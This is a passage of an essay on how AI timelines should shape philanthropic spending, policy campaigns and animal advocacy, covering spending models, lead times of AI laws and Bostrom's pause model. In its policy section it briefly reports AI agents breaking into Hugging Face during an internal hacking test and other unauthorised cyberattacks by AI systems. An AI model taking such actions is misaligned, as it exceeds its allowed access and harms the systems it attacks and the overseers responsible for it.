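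The table shows roughly how much of its fund the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI and how hard it is to make AGI go well.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, because there will be no later chance, but slower spending if AGI is far away, because the funder can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% a year on AI risk, less than the model's recommended rate in all nine cases.

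Following the best schedule instead of spending 4% a year indefinitely raised the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median AGI date was 2030, but by less than 2% when the problem was hard and the median was 2050. A funder that expects AGI late can spend at quite the wrong pace without losing much.

The two models give different results mainly because Cook and Corlouer give no value to leftover money and expect influence to become more expensive. The gap is also smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, and the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best choice was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are a better guide than 35% for a funder that doesn't know which case it is in, though Cook warned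 that the simulation used few samples.

Most of the inputs were guesses to begin with. The model has about forty of them, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". Several have since changed:

- The model's $4 billion for AI safety was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion held by effective altruist donors. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the paper came out. A smaller fund should save more, according to the model. But the new AI fortunes may be far larger than the one that disappeared, which would justify spending faster.
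- The Metaculus median for AGI was 2040 when they wrote and 2033 in early 2026. That also favours faster spending.
- The model largely ignores safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. Governments have since set up AI safety institutes, and if others do much of the work, a donor's own schedule matters less.

The estimate that donors spend at most 3% is out of date too. It relied on Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants and those of Bankman-Fried's foundation, so it is weak evidence of whether donors are spending too slowly now.

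Money and people may also need different schedules. Cook and Corlouer's second model covers skills, trust and staff as well as money, and assumes that these grow by 40% a year at first. In this model, with a 2040 or 2050 median, a group should use up only about 3% of this capacity a year on immediate work and put the rest into growing. Dickens assumed that recruitment yields a 20% annual return and got an even more extreme result, that everyone should recruit until 2050. A movement can't grow at such rates for long, but a few years of rapid growth could still be worth more than the direct work it displaces.

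### What better timelines are worth

If the right pace depends so much on the date, it might seem worth paying a lot for better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates how much. A funder chooses between a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. If it is nearly certain of the medium forecast, then becomes convinced of the short one and changes its spending, its chance of success rises by about 40%, for example from 20% to 28%. A change in the other direction raises the chance by about 20%. (These are rounded figures. Cook's worked examples give 35–45% for the first change and 18–20% for the second.)

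These gains go only to a funder that was very confident and wrong. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast makes almost no difference, because the best schedule for an undecided funder is already a compromise.

The health foundation's two-period choice has the same property. If it ignores a 30% chance that its money will become useless and spends 38% now instead of 56%, it loses less than 2% of the good it could do. But if it spends 38% when its money is certain to become useless, it loses 38%. A foundation with a sensible middle pace therefore doesn't need to revise its budget every time a forecaster changes their median estimate by a year. A foundation that has staked everything on an early or late date has much more to gain from checking that date.

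### A billion dollars for global health

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving described it as a one-off surge. It nearly doubled the total the organisation had committed to those recommendations over the previous decade.

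To spend that much, Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar for health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100 or less, compared with $50 under the old bar. The imaginary foundation's nets, at about $83 per year of life, would pass the new bar but not the old one.

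The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. That money will fund the cheapest ways to save lives, and each additional dollar will then achieve less. So a funder with money now should spend more of it before then. Trammell's patient funder does the reverse, waiting because others are spending too much today. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, and they can start now if someone funds them.

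Transformative AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thinks the world could become massively richer and need less health aid if people navigate the transition safely, so the likelier and sooner this is, the faster it makes sense to spend a fixed budget. It says its leaders disagree about AI timelines. A third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend quickly. Someone who thinks transformative AI is fifty years away could still agree with the decision, so it would be wrong to cite the billion dollars as a bet on short timelines.

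GiveWell was already expanding. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and that grants might approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. GiveWell had also lowered its own threshold from eight to six times its benchmark, which it expected to allow about $90 million in additional grants that year.

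The decision could still be a mistake. Coefficient Giving says it is quite possible that the money it expects won't arrive. Suppose money held back for five years grows by 28% and has a 10% chance of becoming useless. A dollar held back is then worth about $1.15 on average in five years. If the new donors arrive and lower the bar to 500x, that dollar does about 575 units of good, less than the 1,000 it could do today. If they don't arrive and the bar goes back to 2,000x, it does about 2,300. With these numbers, Coefficient Giving should spend its last dollar now only if it is at least 75% sure that the donors will come.

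That calculation leaves out the value of helping charities grow, which could justify spending at a much lower probability. Still, in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving considers future funding equally likely to be much larger than expected or to be low or zero. This uncertainty is a reason to keep some money in reserve, because a reserve does the most good when no one else provides funding.

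Some effective altruists object to the cause as well as the pace, because they think that over ten years the money would do more good in AI safety, biosecurity or protecting American democracy. This objection would be strong if the billion came out of those budgets, but Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its work on AI.

Wagner had earlier objected to the general idea that a health funder who expects AGI soon should spend heavily on quick ways to improve welfare. He thought such a funder should prepare for the changes AGI would bring or try to influence them, and wrote that the alternative "almost seems like parody". He later explained that he meant very large funders and that he admired anyone who gives to effective health charities. His criticism is fair when a large funder does nothing else. But a funder can do both, as Coefficient Giving does by also running a smaller programme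 on how AI will affect the world's poor, and children vaccinated this year will benefit whatever happens with AI.

### Donations from AI fortunes

Much of the money that Coefficient Giving expects would come from people who own shares in AI companies. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) estimated that three groups held about $370 billion for charity. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion, and its employees had an estimated $60 billion in charitable funds. If the three groups spent 10% of the total each year, they would spend $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year because they were worried about AI, annual spending would be over $100 billion.

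Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so even the higher figure would raise the total by only about a sixth. But few existing charities suit these donors. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year could pay for six Gates Foundations or a hundred GiveWells.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast the donors give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, considers the numbers reasonable rough estimates but warns that the range of outcomes is very wide. The political theorist Rob Reich notes that in two earlier waves of new wealth, even the wealthy gave only about 1–1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to get them to give more. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4–6 billion a year. Reich expects many new donors to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction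 but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replies that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, though Reich notes that this average includes people who leave their money there for life.

Reich also acknowledges that the estimate could be too low, because donors who believe AGI will bring abundance in ten or twenty years have strong reason to give before then. If they instead keep their money invested for decades, that would be some evidence that they don't expect what their companies predict, or that they expect their money to be even more useful once that abundance arrives.

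Only part of the money would go to any one cause. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a research institute in Washington, calculates that a third of it would give global development more than $12 billion a year, close to France's entire foreign aid budget. CGD suggests spending some of this on new vaccines, since taking a single vaccine through early trials costs $319–469 million after allowing for failures. The amount a cause receives each year is the value of the shares multiplied by the fraction donors give that year and the fraction of those gifts that goes to the cause. If all three are half as large as expected, the cause gets an eighth of the expected amount.

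AI safety may have the opposite problem and receive more money than it can use. In a scenario from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), donations to the field jump from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when owners of OpenAI and Anthropic shares can sell them. The field could spend only $0.92 billion of that effectively. Unspent money would build up to about $20 billion by 2032, and the field would catch up only in 2033. Chuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and the jump is this large because he assumes that both companies' shares become easy to sell in the same year.

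If transformative AI arrived in 2030, most of that $20 billion would come too late. So a safety funder with cash in 2026 can probably do more good by training researchers and starting organisations than by saving, because the field will soon have plenty of money but may not have enough people. Coefficient Giving is doing something similar in global health. It is offering people who can start or expand funds devoted to a single problem between $200,000 and more than $50 million each, and it favours funds that could later spend at least $100 million from other donors.

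### Mission hedging

A funder that keeps some of its money to spend later can invest it through mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most when the problem it works on is worst. For example, a charity that works on AI risk might buy shares in AI companies, so that it has more money if AI advances quickly and its work becomes more urgent.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or to stall. The money would grow to $130 million in either case if invested in an index fund. If invested in AI shares, it would grow to $220 million if AI advances and fall to $40 million if it stalls, which also averages $130 million. Suppose also that the good done is the square root of the money spent, multiplied by how urgent the work is.

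| When the work is more urgent | Good done with AI shares, compared with the index fund |
|---|---|
| Three times as urgent if AI advances quickly | 11% more |
| Equally urgent either way | 7% less |
| Three times as urgent if AI stalls | 26% less |

The first row fits many AI safety funders. The last fits a health foundation that expects AI to make poor people much richer, because if AI stalls, malaria will still be there and the foundation will have lost most of its money. If the foundation instead expects growth to bypass the poor while automation destroys their jobs, the need will be greater when AI advances, so AI shares become a hedge for it too.

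Hedging can fail even for a safety funder. Shares may rise only after companies have made the important decisions, and a charity that owns part of a company may find it harder to support laws that would reduce its profits. The field is also heavily hedged already, because much of its future money depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI advances quickly, AI safety groups may have billions more than they can use, but if the companies' shares collapse, those groups may struggle to pay their staff. A small safety funder should therefore consider what the rest of the field owns, and might do more good by holding cash or bonds that would keep research groups open after a crash.

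Global health charities face a worse version of this risk. Donors whose wealth comes from AI will have the most to give during an AI boom and the least if AI stalls, which may be when poor countries need help most. Before a charity doubles its staff to prepare for these gifts, it should try to get several years of funding in cash.

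## Timing campaigns and policy demands

A funder can change its budget within a year, but a campaign usually takes much longer to change anything. Legislators have to pass a law, officials have to write detailed rules, and companies have to comply. The imaginary health foundation's six-year campaign against lead would finish too late if growth jumped in five years. Before committing to a campaign, a group should estimate how long it will take and how likely the transition is to come first.

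### The lead times of two AI laws

If the hazard rate is constant, the comparison uses the same term as the obsolescence discount:

chance that a law takes effect in time = exp(−hazard rate × lead time)

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. Its duties apply in stages. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit assessment, were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. That is 6.6 years after the proposal. If the transition has a hazard rate of 10% a year, a law with that lead time has a 52% chance of taking effect before the transition. Without the postponement, the chance would have been 59%.

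Illinois looks much faster. Its governor signed SB 315, a safety law for the largest AI developers, on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The lead time of 1.5 years from signing to the audit requirement gives an 86% chance.

The comparison isn't fair because the European count starts with the first proposal and the Illinois count starts with the governor's signature. Counted from the day the AI Act entered into force, its high-risk duties start to apply after 3.3 years, which gives a 72% chance. A campaign group's lead time also includes the time it spends persuading somebody to propose a law. If the persuasion and the votes took three years in Illinois, the full lead time would be 4.5 years and the chance would be 64%.

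The right hazard rate depends on what the law is for. A law against lead is useful until the transition, which has about a 3.6% chance per year of beginning under the starting split. A law that makes AI developers more careful has to be in place before very capable AI arrives. The average forecast was a 37% chance of such AI arriving before 2030, which now works out to about 15% a year.

| Lead time | 3.6% hazard | 10% hazard | 15% hazard |
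|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (Illinois audits, from signature) | 95% | 86% | 80% |
| 3.3 years (EU high-risk duties, from entry into force) | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| 6.6 years (EU high-risk duties, from proposal) | 79% | 52% | 37% |

At a 15% hazard, a law that takes 6.6 years is a better demand than one that takes 1.5 years only if it does more than twice as much good, assuming both are equally likely to pass.

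The same arithmetic helps a group decide whether to campaign now or wait a year. Waiting reduces the chance of being in time by about a tenth at a 10% hazard, and by about 14% at a 15% hazard. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning now should wait if its chance next year would be above roughly 22% or 23%, depending on the hazard. A favourable election could easily improve its chances that much. So short timelines are a weaker reason to rush than they seem, at least for a campaign that can only be fought once. By waiting, a campaign against lead poisoning would also lose a year of protection for children.

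### Policy windows

A campaign's chance of winning can jump within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained such jumps with the idea of a policy window. In his account, officials' worries, specialists' proposals and the political mood mostly develop separately. A new law becomes likely when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a willing government come together, often after a disaster or an election. The window can close within months if the public loses interest, another crisis takes over, or politicians do something small and feel they have dealt with the matter.

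Good proposals take years to develop, so a group that starts writing one after a disaster will probably be too late. Advocates need a draft bill beforehand, and legislators from more than one party who are willing to sponsor it. They should know which agency would enforce the law, what enforcement would cost, and which concessions would make the bill worthless. It helps a lot if another government has already passed a similar law, because nervous legislators can see that it did no serious harm.

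### What was ready in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach, which began in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, was the best known of several unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems that year. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, other AI leaders said governments could help supervise development. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear what that would mean in practice or how much oversight the companies would accept.

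The governor of Illinois signed the law about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the law was not a response to it. Legislators modelled it on laws that California and New York had adopted in late 2025, and added the yearly audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The bill passed the state's House unanimously, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). So a movement with a tested proposal can sometimes win without a crisis, though the bill's House sponsor cited earlier incidents, including the use of AI to attack a water utility.

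Congress also had a draft law to start from, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published in June. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and after the breach they introduced a version of it as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty to take care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

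Other responses look more improvised. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not cover a repeat of the incident that prompted it. Congress can still close this gap, but specialists with a draft already on file might have avoided it.

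On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord wasn't entirely new, because in June President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

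The accord does set early deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is a year before Illinois requires audits. A company can drop a voluntary promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive, but auditors who start work this winter could develop methods that states later require.

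The November elections created a better opportunity to press for AI policy. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

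Trump still dislikes anything that could hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats could need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate. A bill that already has Republican sponsors is therefore much more useful than a stronger one that only Democrats support. Other issues are also competing for attention. Many voters care about data centres because of their electricity bills, and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia has led Congress to focus on chip exports.

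States may be quicker. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and a group with the Illinois text and people who can defend it could take it to all six in the spring.

### Asking early and asking too early

Laws tend to last, which is a strong reason to ask for them early. An economist traced more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. A measure that gets 51% of the vote is usually much like one that gets 49%, so comparing them shows what difference winning makes. Winning made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. The effect is less than 100 points because states repeal some policies that pass and later adopt some that fail. Legislation in Congress was similarly persistent.

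AI laws may be less durable than that. Policies that affected more people or got more news coverage persisted less, and a major AI law would do both. None of the policies in the study had to survive a transition. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a narrow win now is pointless because politicians will reverse it in a few years.

A law's persistence is a drawback if the law is bad. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards, the system for checking compliance and the official guidelines weren't ready, according to the law firm Cobalt. The law survived, so its supporters kept most of what they had won, but companies that had prepared for the original August 2026 deadline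 may take the next one less seriously.

Illinois could have similar trouble. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law makes auditors judge AI safety before there are agreed national standards for doing so. The 18 months before the first audits may not be enough time to write those standards. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the law, sees another weakness. Auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but a company can follow its plan fully and still release something dangerous. Even so, he calls the law a huge step forward, which seems right, because campaigners can strengthen it later.

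The most worrying kind of early law is a weak one that prevents stronger ones. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At a 15% annual hazard, there is a 36% chance that very capable AI arrives during those three years. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of such a provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The industry replies that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. This is a fair complaint, but a national minimum that states may exceed would address much of it, and Trahan proposed roughly this in November. Campaigners should decide before negotiations start whether they would accept a national law that overrides stronger state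 laws, because whatever they accept could last for decades.

Campaigners who predict an early disaster can also lose credibility, as Ord warned. They can reduce this risk by making conditional demands, such as requiring a company to stop if its model tries to break out of a test. This demand doesn't depend on any date, and campaigners won't be discredited if no model ever tries to break out.

One reason to campaign before experts agree on the best policy is that campaigners learn a good deal about a policy by trying to pass it. Legislators and opponents raise problems that researchers never considered, and a group that has never negotiated a small bill will probably handle a large one badly.

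### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Some campaigners demand a pause in AI development rather than rules for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a pause would do the most good, counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal disease who is considering risky surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

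Bostrom assumes that people will live another 40 years on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

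People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40) and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The table gives the delays that follow from this formula.

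| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is best only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it hardly falls, waiting achieves nothing, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. (If the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the model recommends never launching.)

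Bostrom then allows the pace of safety work to change. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the dangerous system exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help them. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress after that point, then about a year of fairly rapid progress before the easy gains run out. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

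This result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely. He plans to analyse that view separately, so the 2026 paper is not his overall verdict on a pause.

The model also overstates how many people now alive would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 11 years rather than 8 months. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the correct answer is still likely to be years.

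It is also unclear whether anyone could stop at the right moment. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone would soon lose its lead. The danger might also start before deployment, as it did at Hugging Face. The most valuable part of the pause might last only weeks, far less time than any legislature needs to pass a law. Campaigners who accept Bostrom's argument for a late pause should therefore start early, by asking for a standing power to halt a system that fails its tests. The Senate draft and a corrected Kill Switch Act could both provide that power.

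Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the demand for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might convince people that pausing is useless. AI work could move to military projects or to less careful countries, and AI companies could unite against safety researchers. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they are a reason to design a demand carefully rather than to make none. A failed campaign might even help, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a compromise.

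### Demands for two, ten and twenty years

In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) set out how strategy should depend on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. He gave a 70% probability that national policy would have no strong effect before 2030, because big shifts in public opinion probably take more than seven years. For an early arrival, he therefore preferred working with the companies already building AI and reaching out to senior researchers and highly motivated young people. For a late arrival, he preferred building a larger community, including in China, and working with governments. He was only fairly confident that working with governments suits a late arrival better, giving a 65% probability that it is more promising then than under an early one.

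Four years later, some of this looks too pessimistic about politics. Public opinion moved faster than he expected, and three states now have laws for frontier developers. But Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, and nobody knows yet whether the state laws will have a strong effect. He also leaned towards not publicising the risks of AGI if it was coming soon, in case governments noticed its power and joined the race, but he meant this only for the period when governments knew little about AGI, which has now ended.

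Campos also thought that short timelines call for bolder strategies, since there is no time for slow and safe ones. Funders should be careful with this advice, because a gamble that ruins a movement's reputation does the most damage if AI arrives late, which is still quite likely.

The table below sorts some demands by the time available. The second column shows the time from now until very capable AI, and the third shows the time from now until the transition.

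| Time available | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Company promises with public deadlines, incident reports, a power to halt dangerous systems | Promises from AI and drug companies on prices for poor countries |
| 10 years | Binding safety standards, trained auditors, a regulator with its own experts | Laws against lead, faster approval of new medicines |
| 20 years | Treaties with inspections, safety features in chips, close ties with Chinese researchers | International rules on patents for medicines that AI discovers |

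Company promises usually have the shortest lead time, and campaigners outside AI have won them for years, for example from food companies that agreed to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Treaties have the longest lead time, so work on them can't wait until the two-year demands succeed or fail.

Where possible, a group should choose demands that it can win quickly and that make later ones easier to win. Suppose it wins compulsory incident reporting next year. If very capable AI arrives in 2029, officials will at least know what has been going wrong. If it arrives in 2037, the group will have ten years of reports to use as evidence for binding standards, and officials will have learned to interpret them.

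## A worked case in animal advocacy

Farmed animal advocates have argued in unusual detail about how transformative AI would affect their plans. Suppose a fund spends $10 million a year in ways fairly typical of the movement. It spends $4 million persuading food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens and holding them to their pledges. It puts $2 million each into new welfare laws, alternative proteins (plant-based meat, and cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells), and building the movement, for example by training campaigners.

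Little of this money helps animals in the year the fund spends it. Many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, according to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025). Laws usually take longer, and a student who joins a campaign group today may do their most important work in the 2040s.

### How long a pledge stays relevant

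*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, 2025) grew out of advice on this problem that the campaign group Anima International commissioned. Vaintrob and West planned to spend two days on it and took about three. Neither works in animal welfare, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions as best guesses. They also expect transformative AI soon, and think that by 2035 little about the world will be as it is today.

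Vaintrob and West separate work that helps animals before the transition from work meant to have effects that last through it. They count a cage-free campaign's benefits after the transition as roughly zero unless someone can give a specific reason why companies would still keep their pledges. Before funding anything aimed at the world after the transition, they also ask for a specific reason to expect a good effect. Without one, they argue, a project is about as likely to do harm as good. This is their reply to some advocates who argue that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth a lot.

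Vaintrob and West's main example is Anima's work in Poland. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, Šimčikas had used a curve under which companies' pledges stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West replaced it with a curve that allows for AI, which reduced the median to nine years.

The nine-year median doesn't quite fit their description of the method, a loss of 10% a year, which would give a median of 6.6 years. A nine-year median requires a loss of about 7.4% a year, or a 10% annual loss that starts two and a half years from now. They don't strongly endorse their curve, and both medians are far below 37.

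The 37-year figure is no more reliable. In the comments on his estimate, Šimčikas says he relied on a forecast that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as they do now, and 12% as many in 2122. He lowered the 2122 figure only slightly for the risk of human extinction, and later said he could have allowed for more risk.

A shorter median matters most if the pledge's benefits would otherwise have lasted. Suppose a campaign takes effect in four years. If the companies would never have changed without it, cutting the median from 37 years to nine removes about 80% of the campaign's value. If they would have gone cage-free on their own 15 years later, the cut removes only about 46%, because the campaign would have added nothing after year 19 anyway. The Humane League, a campaign group, finds no evidence that its cage-free campaigns merely speed up changes that would happen anyway,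 so on its own view, an early transition would remove more of their value. Its published estimate doesn't show this because it counts each hen once and doesn't multiply by years of benefit.

Vaintrob and West also offer a simpler rule, which they call viable but very simplistic: ignore any benefit more than ten years away. This is too strict for anyone unsure when the transition will happen, since a benefit in year 15 is worthless only if the transition is certain to come first. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the review, expects AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work and is happy with a discount of 3% a year. The economist Zach Groff, who did the study of close state referendums, thinks it more likely than not that AGI's impact will take over ten years to arrive or won't be that radical.

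### Six futures for McDonald's eggs

Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's grants for farmed animals, asked why the review gave so little value to anything after the transition. He had been pessimistic about AI's near-term effect on animals in Open Philanthropy's 2023 *What could AI mean for animals?*, and a bit more optimistic about the longer run. He now described six ways the world might look in 2050 and considered whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. Dickens, who modelled how AI timelines affect giving, then assigned rough probabilities to the six scenarios.

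| The world in 2050 | Does the policy still matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
| People remain, but eat cultivated meat or something stranger | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| Everything changes, but McDonald's survives | Bollard thinks so | Low |
| AGI is about as important as the internet | Yes | About zero |
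| Nobody has built AGI | Yes | 15% |

Bollard didn't think the first three were obviously more likely than the last three. If the two halves of the table are equally likely, the policy has a 50% chance of mattering in 2050, which implies a loss of about 2.7% a year. Under Dickens's numbers, the chance is 15–20%. That is very close to the 15% implied by a nine-year median, though Dickens's figure comes mostly from a 50% probability that everyone is dead. The starting split of transition dates gives about a 56% chance of no transition by 2050, so a planner who accepts that split should favor Bollard's numbers over Dickens's.

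West replied that nobody should assume by default that the policy would keep its value, though he wasn't claiming McDonald's would drop it. Some companies have felt justified in abandoning their pledges after a 40% rise in egg prices, and a complete upheaval of the economy would be a better excuse. By the time McDonald's had no human workers, someone would probably also have found a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages. The new method might be even crueller, and a promise about cages wouldn't prevent it.

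Dickens doubts that McDonald's would survive, because AI could bring a thousand years' worth of change in a decade, and nobody in the Middle Ages could have imagined a fast-food chain. Michael St Jules answered that most of the same people would still be alive after such a decade. Tastes seem to change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, so people who grew up with McDonald's might go on wanting it. This is a good reply about demand, but it doesn't show that the pledge would keep its value. St Jules also pointed out that if automation made everyone very rich, the extra cost of cage-free eggs would hardly matter, and companies might have switched without any campaign. In that case, the campaigners of 2026 would have helped hens only in the years before the companies would have switched anyway.

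### Vaintrob and West's verdicts

The review concludes that radical changes to animal advocacy aren't yet warranted. Its verdicts on particular kinds of work are more critical.

| Kind of work | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in ordinary campaigns, and raising money from people who invested in AI | Do it | It can help animals soon |
| Pledges, laws and alternative proteins | Prefer whatever pays off quickly | The transition could make slow projects obsolete |
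| Campaigns against harmful AI on farms | Don't | Lobbying would take years |
| Preventing the lock-in of bad rules | Research it first | The effects could last through the transition |
| Wild animals | Explore | Farmed animals may stop being profitable |
| Giving AI systems animal-friendly values | Only for people well placed to do it | The values may not last, and could backfire |

AI on farms mostly means precision livestock farming, in which sensors and software monitor individual animals. The technology could help or harm them. According to *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?*, AI could check farm footage to see whether companies keep their welfare promises. But the industry can use the same tools as campaigners, and companies might claim that close monitoring makes it unnecessary to get rid of cages. Vaintrob and West like the idea of using the technology to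 improve welfare but advise against lobbying to restrict it, because the rules might arrive just as the technology they cover becomes obsolete.

Vaintrob and West's example of a dangerous lock-in is an American rule under which the Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products. A similar future law, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep farms profitable even if nobody wanted to eat the animals. International agreements to protect "historical practices" could do the same. They consider this the most promising area for further research, but found no specific project that was ready for much funding.

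They focus on wild animals because they expect some technology to replace farm animals, as tractors replaced oxen. People might then keep animals mainly out of affection for nature, and most of the remaining suffering would be in the wild. A planner with longer timelines has less reason to focus on wild animals, because farmed animals will need help until the replacement arrives.

They also advise building flexible capacity, meaning people and money that can move to whatever turns out to work, rather than a mass movement around AI and animals. That seems right for now, because a mass movement needs a demand and nobody has found a good one.

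### Three other plans

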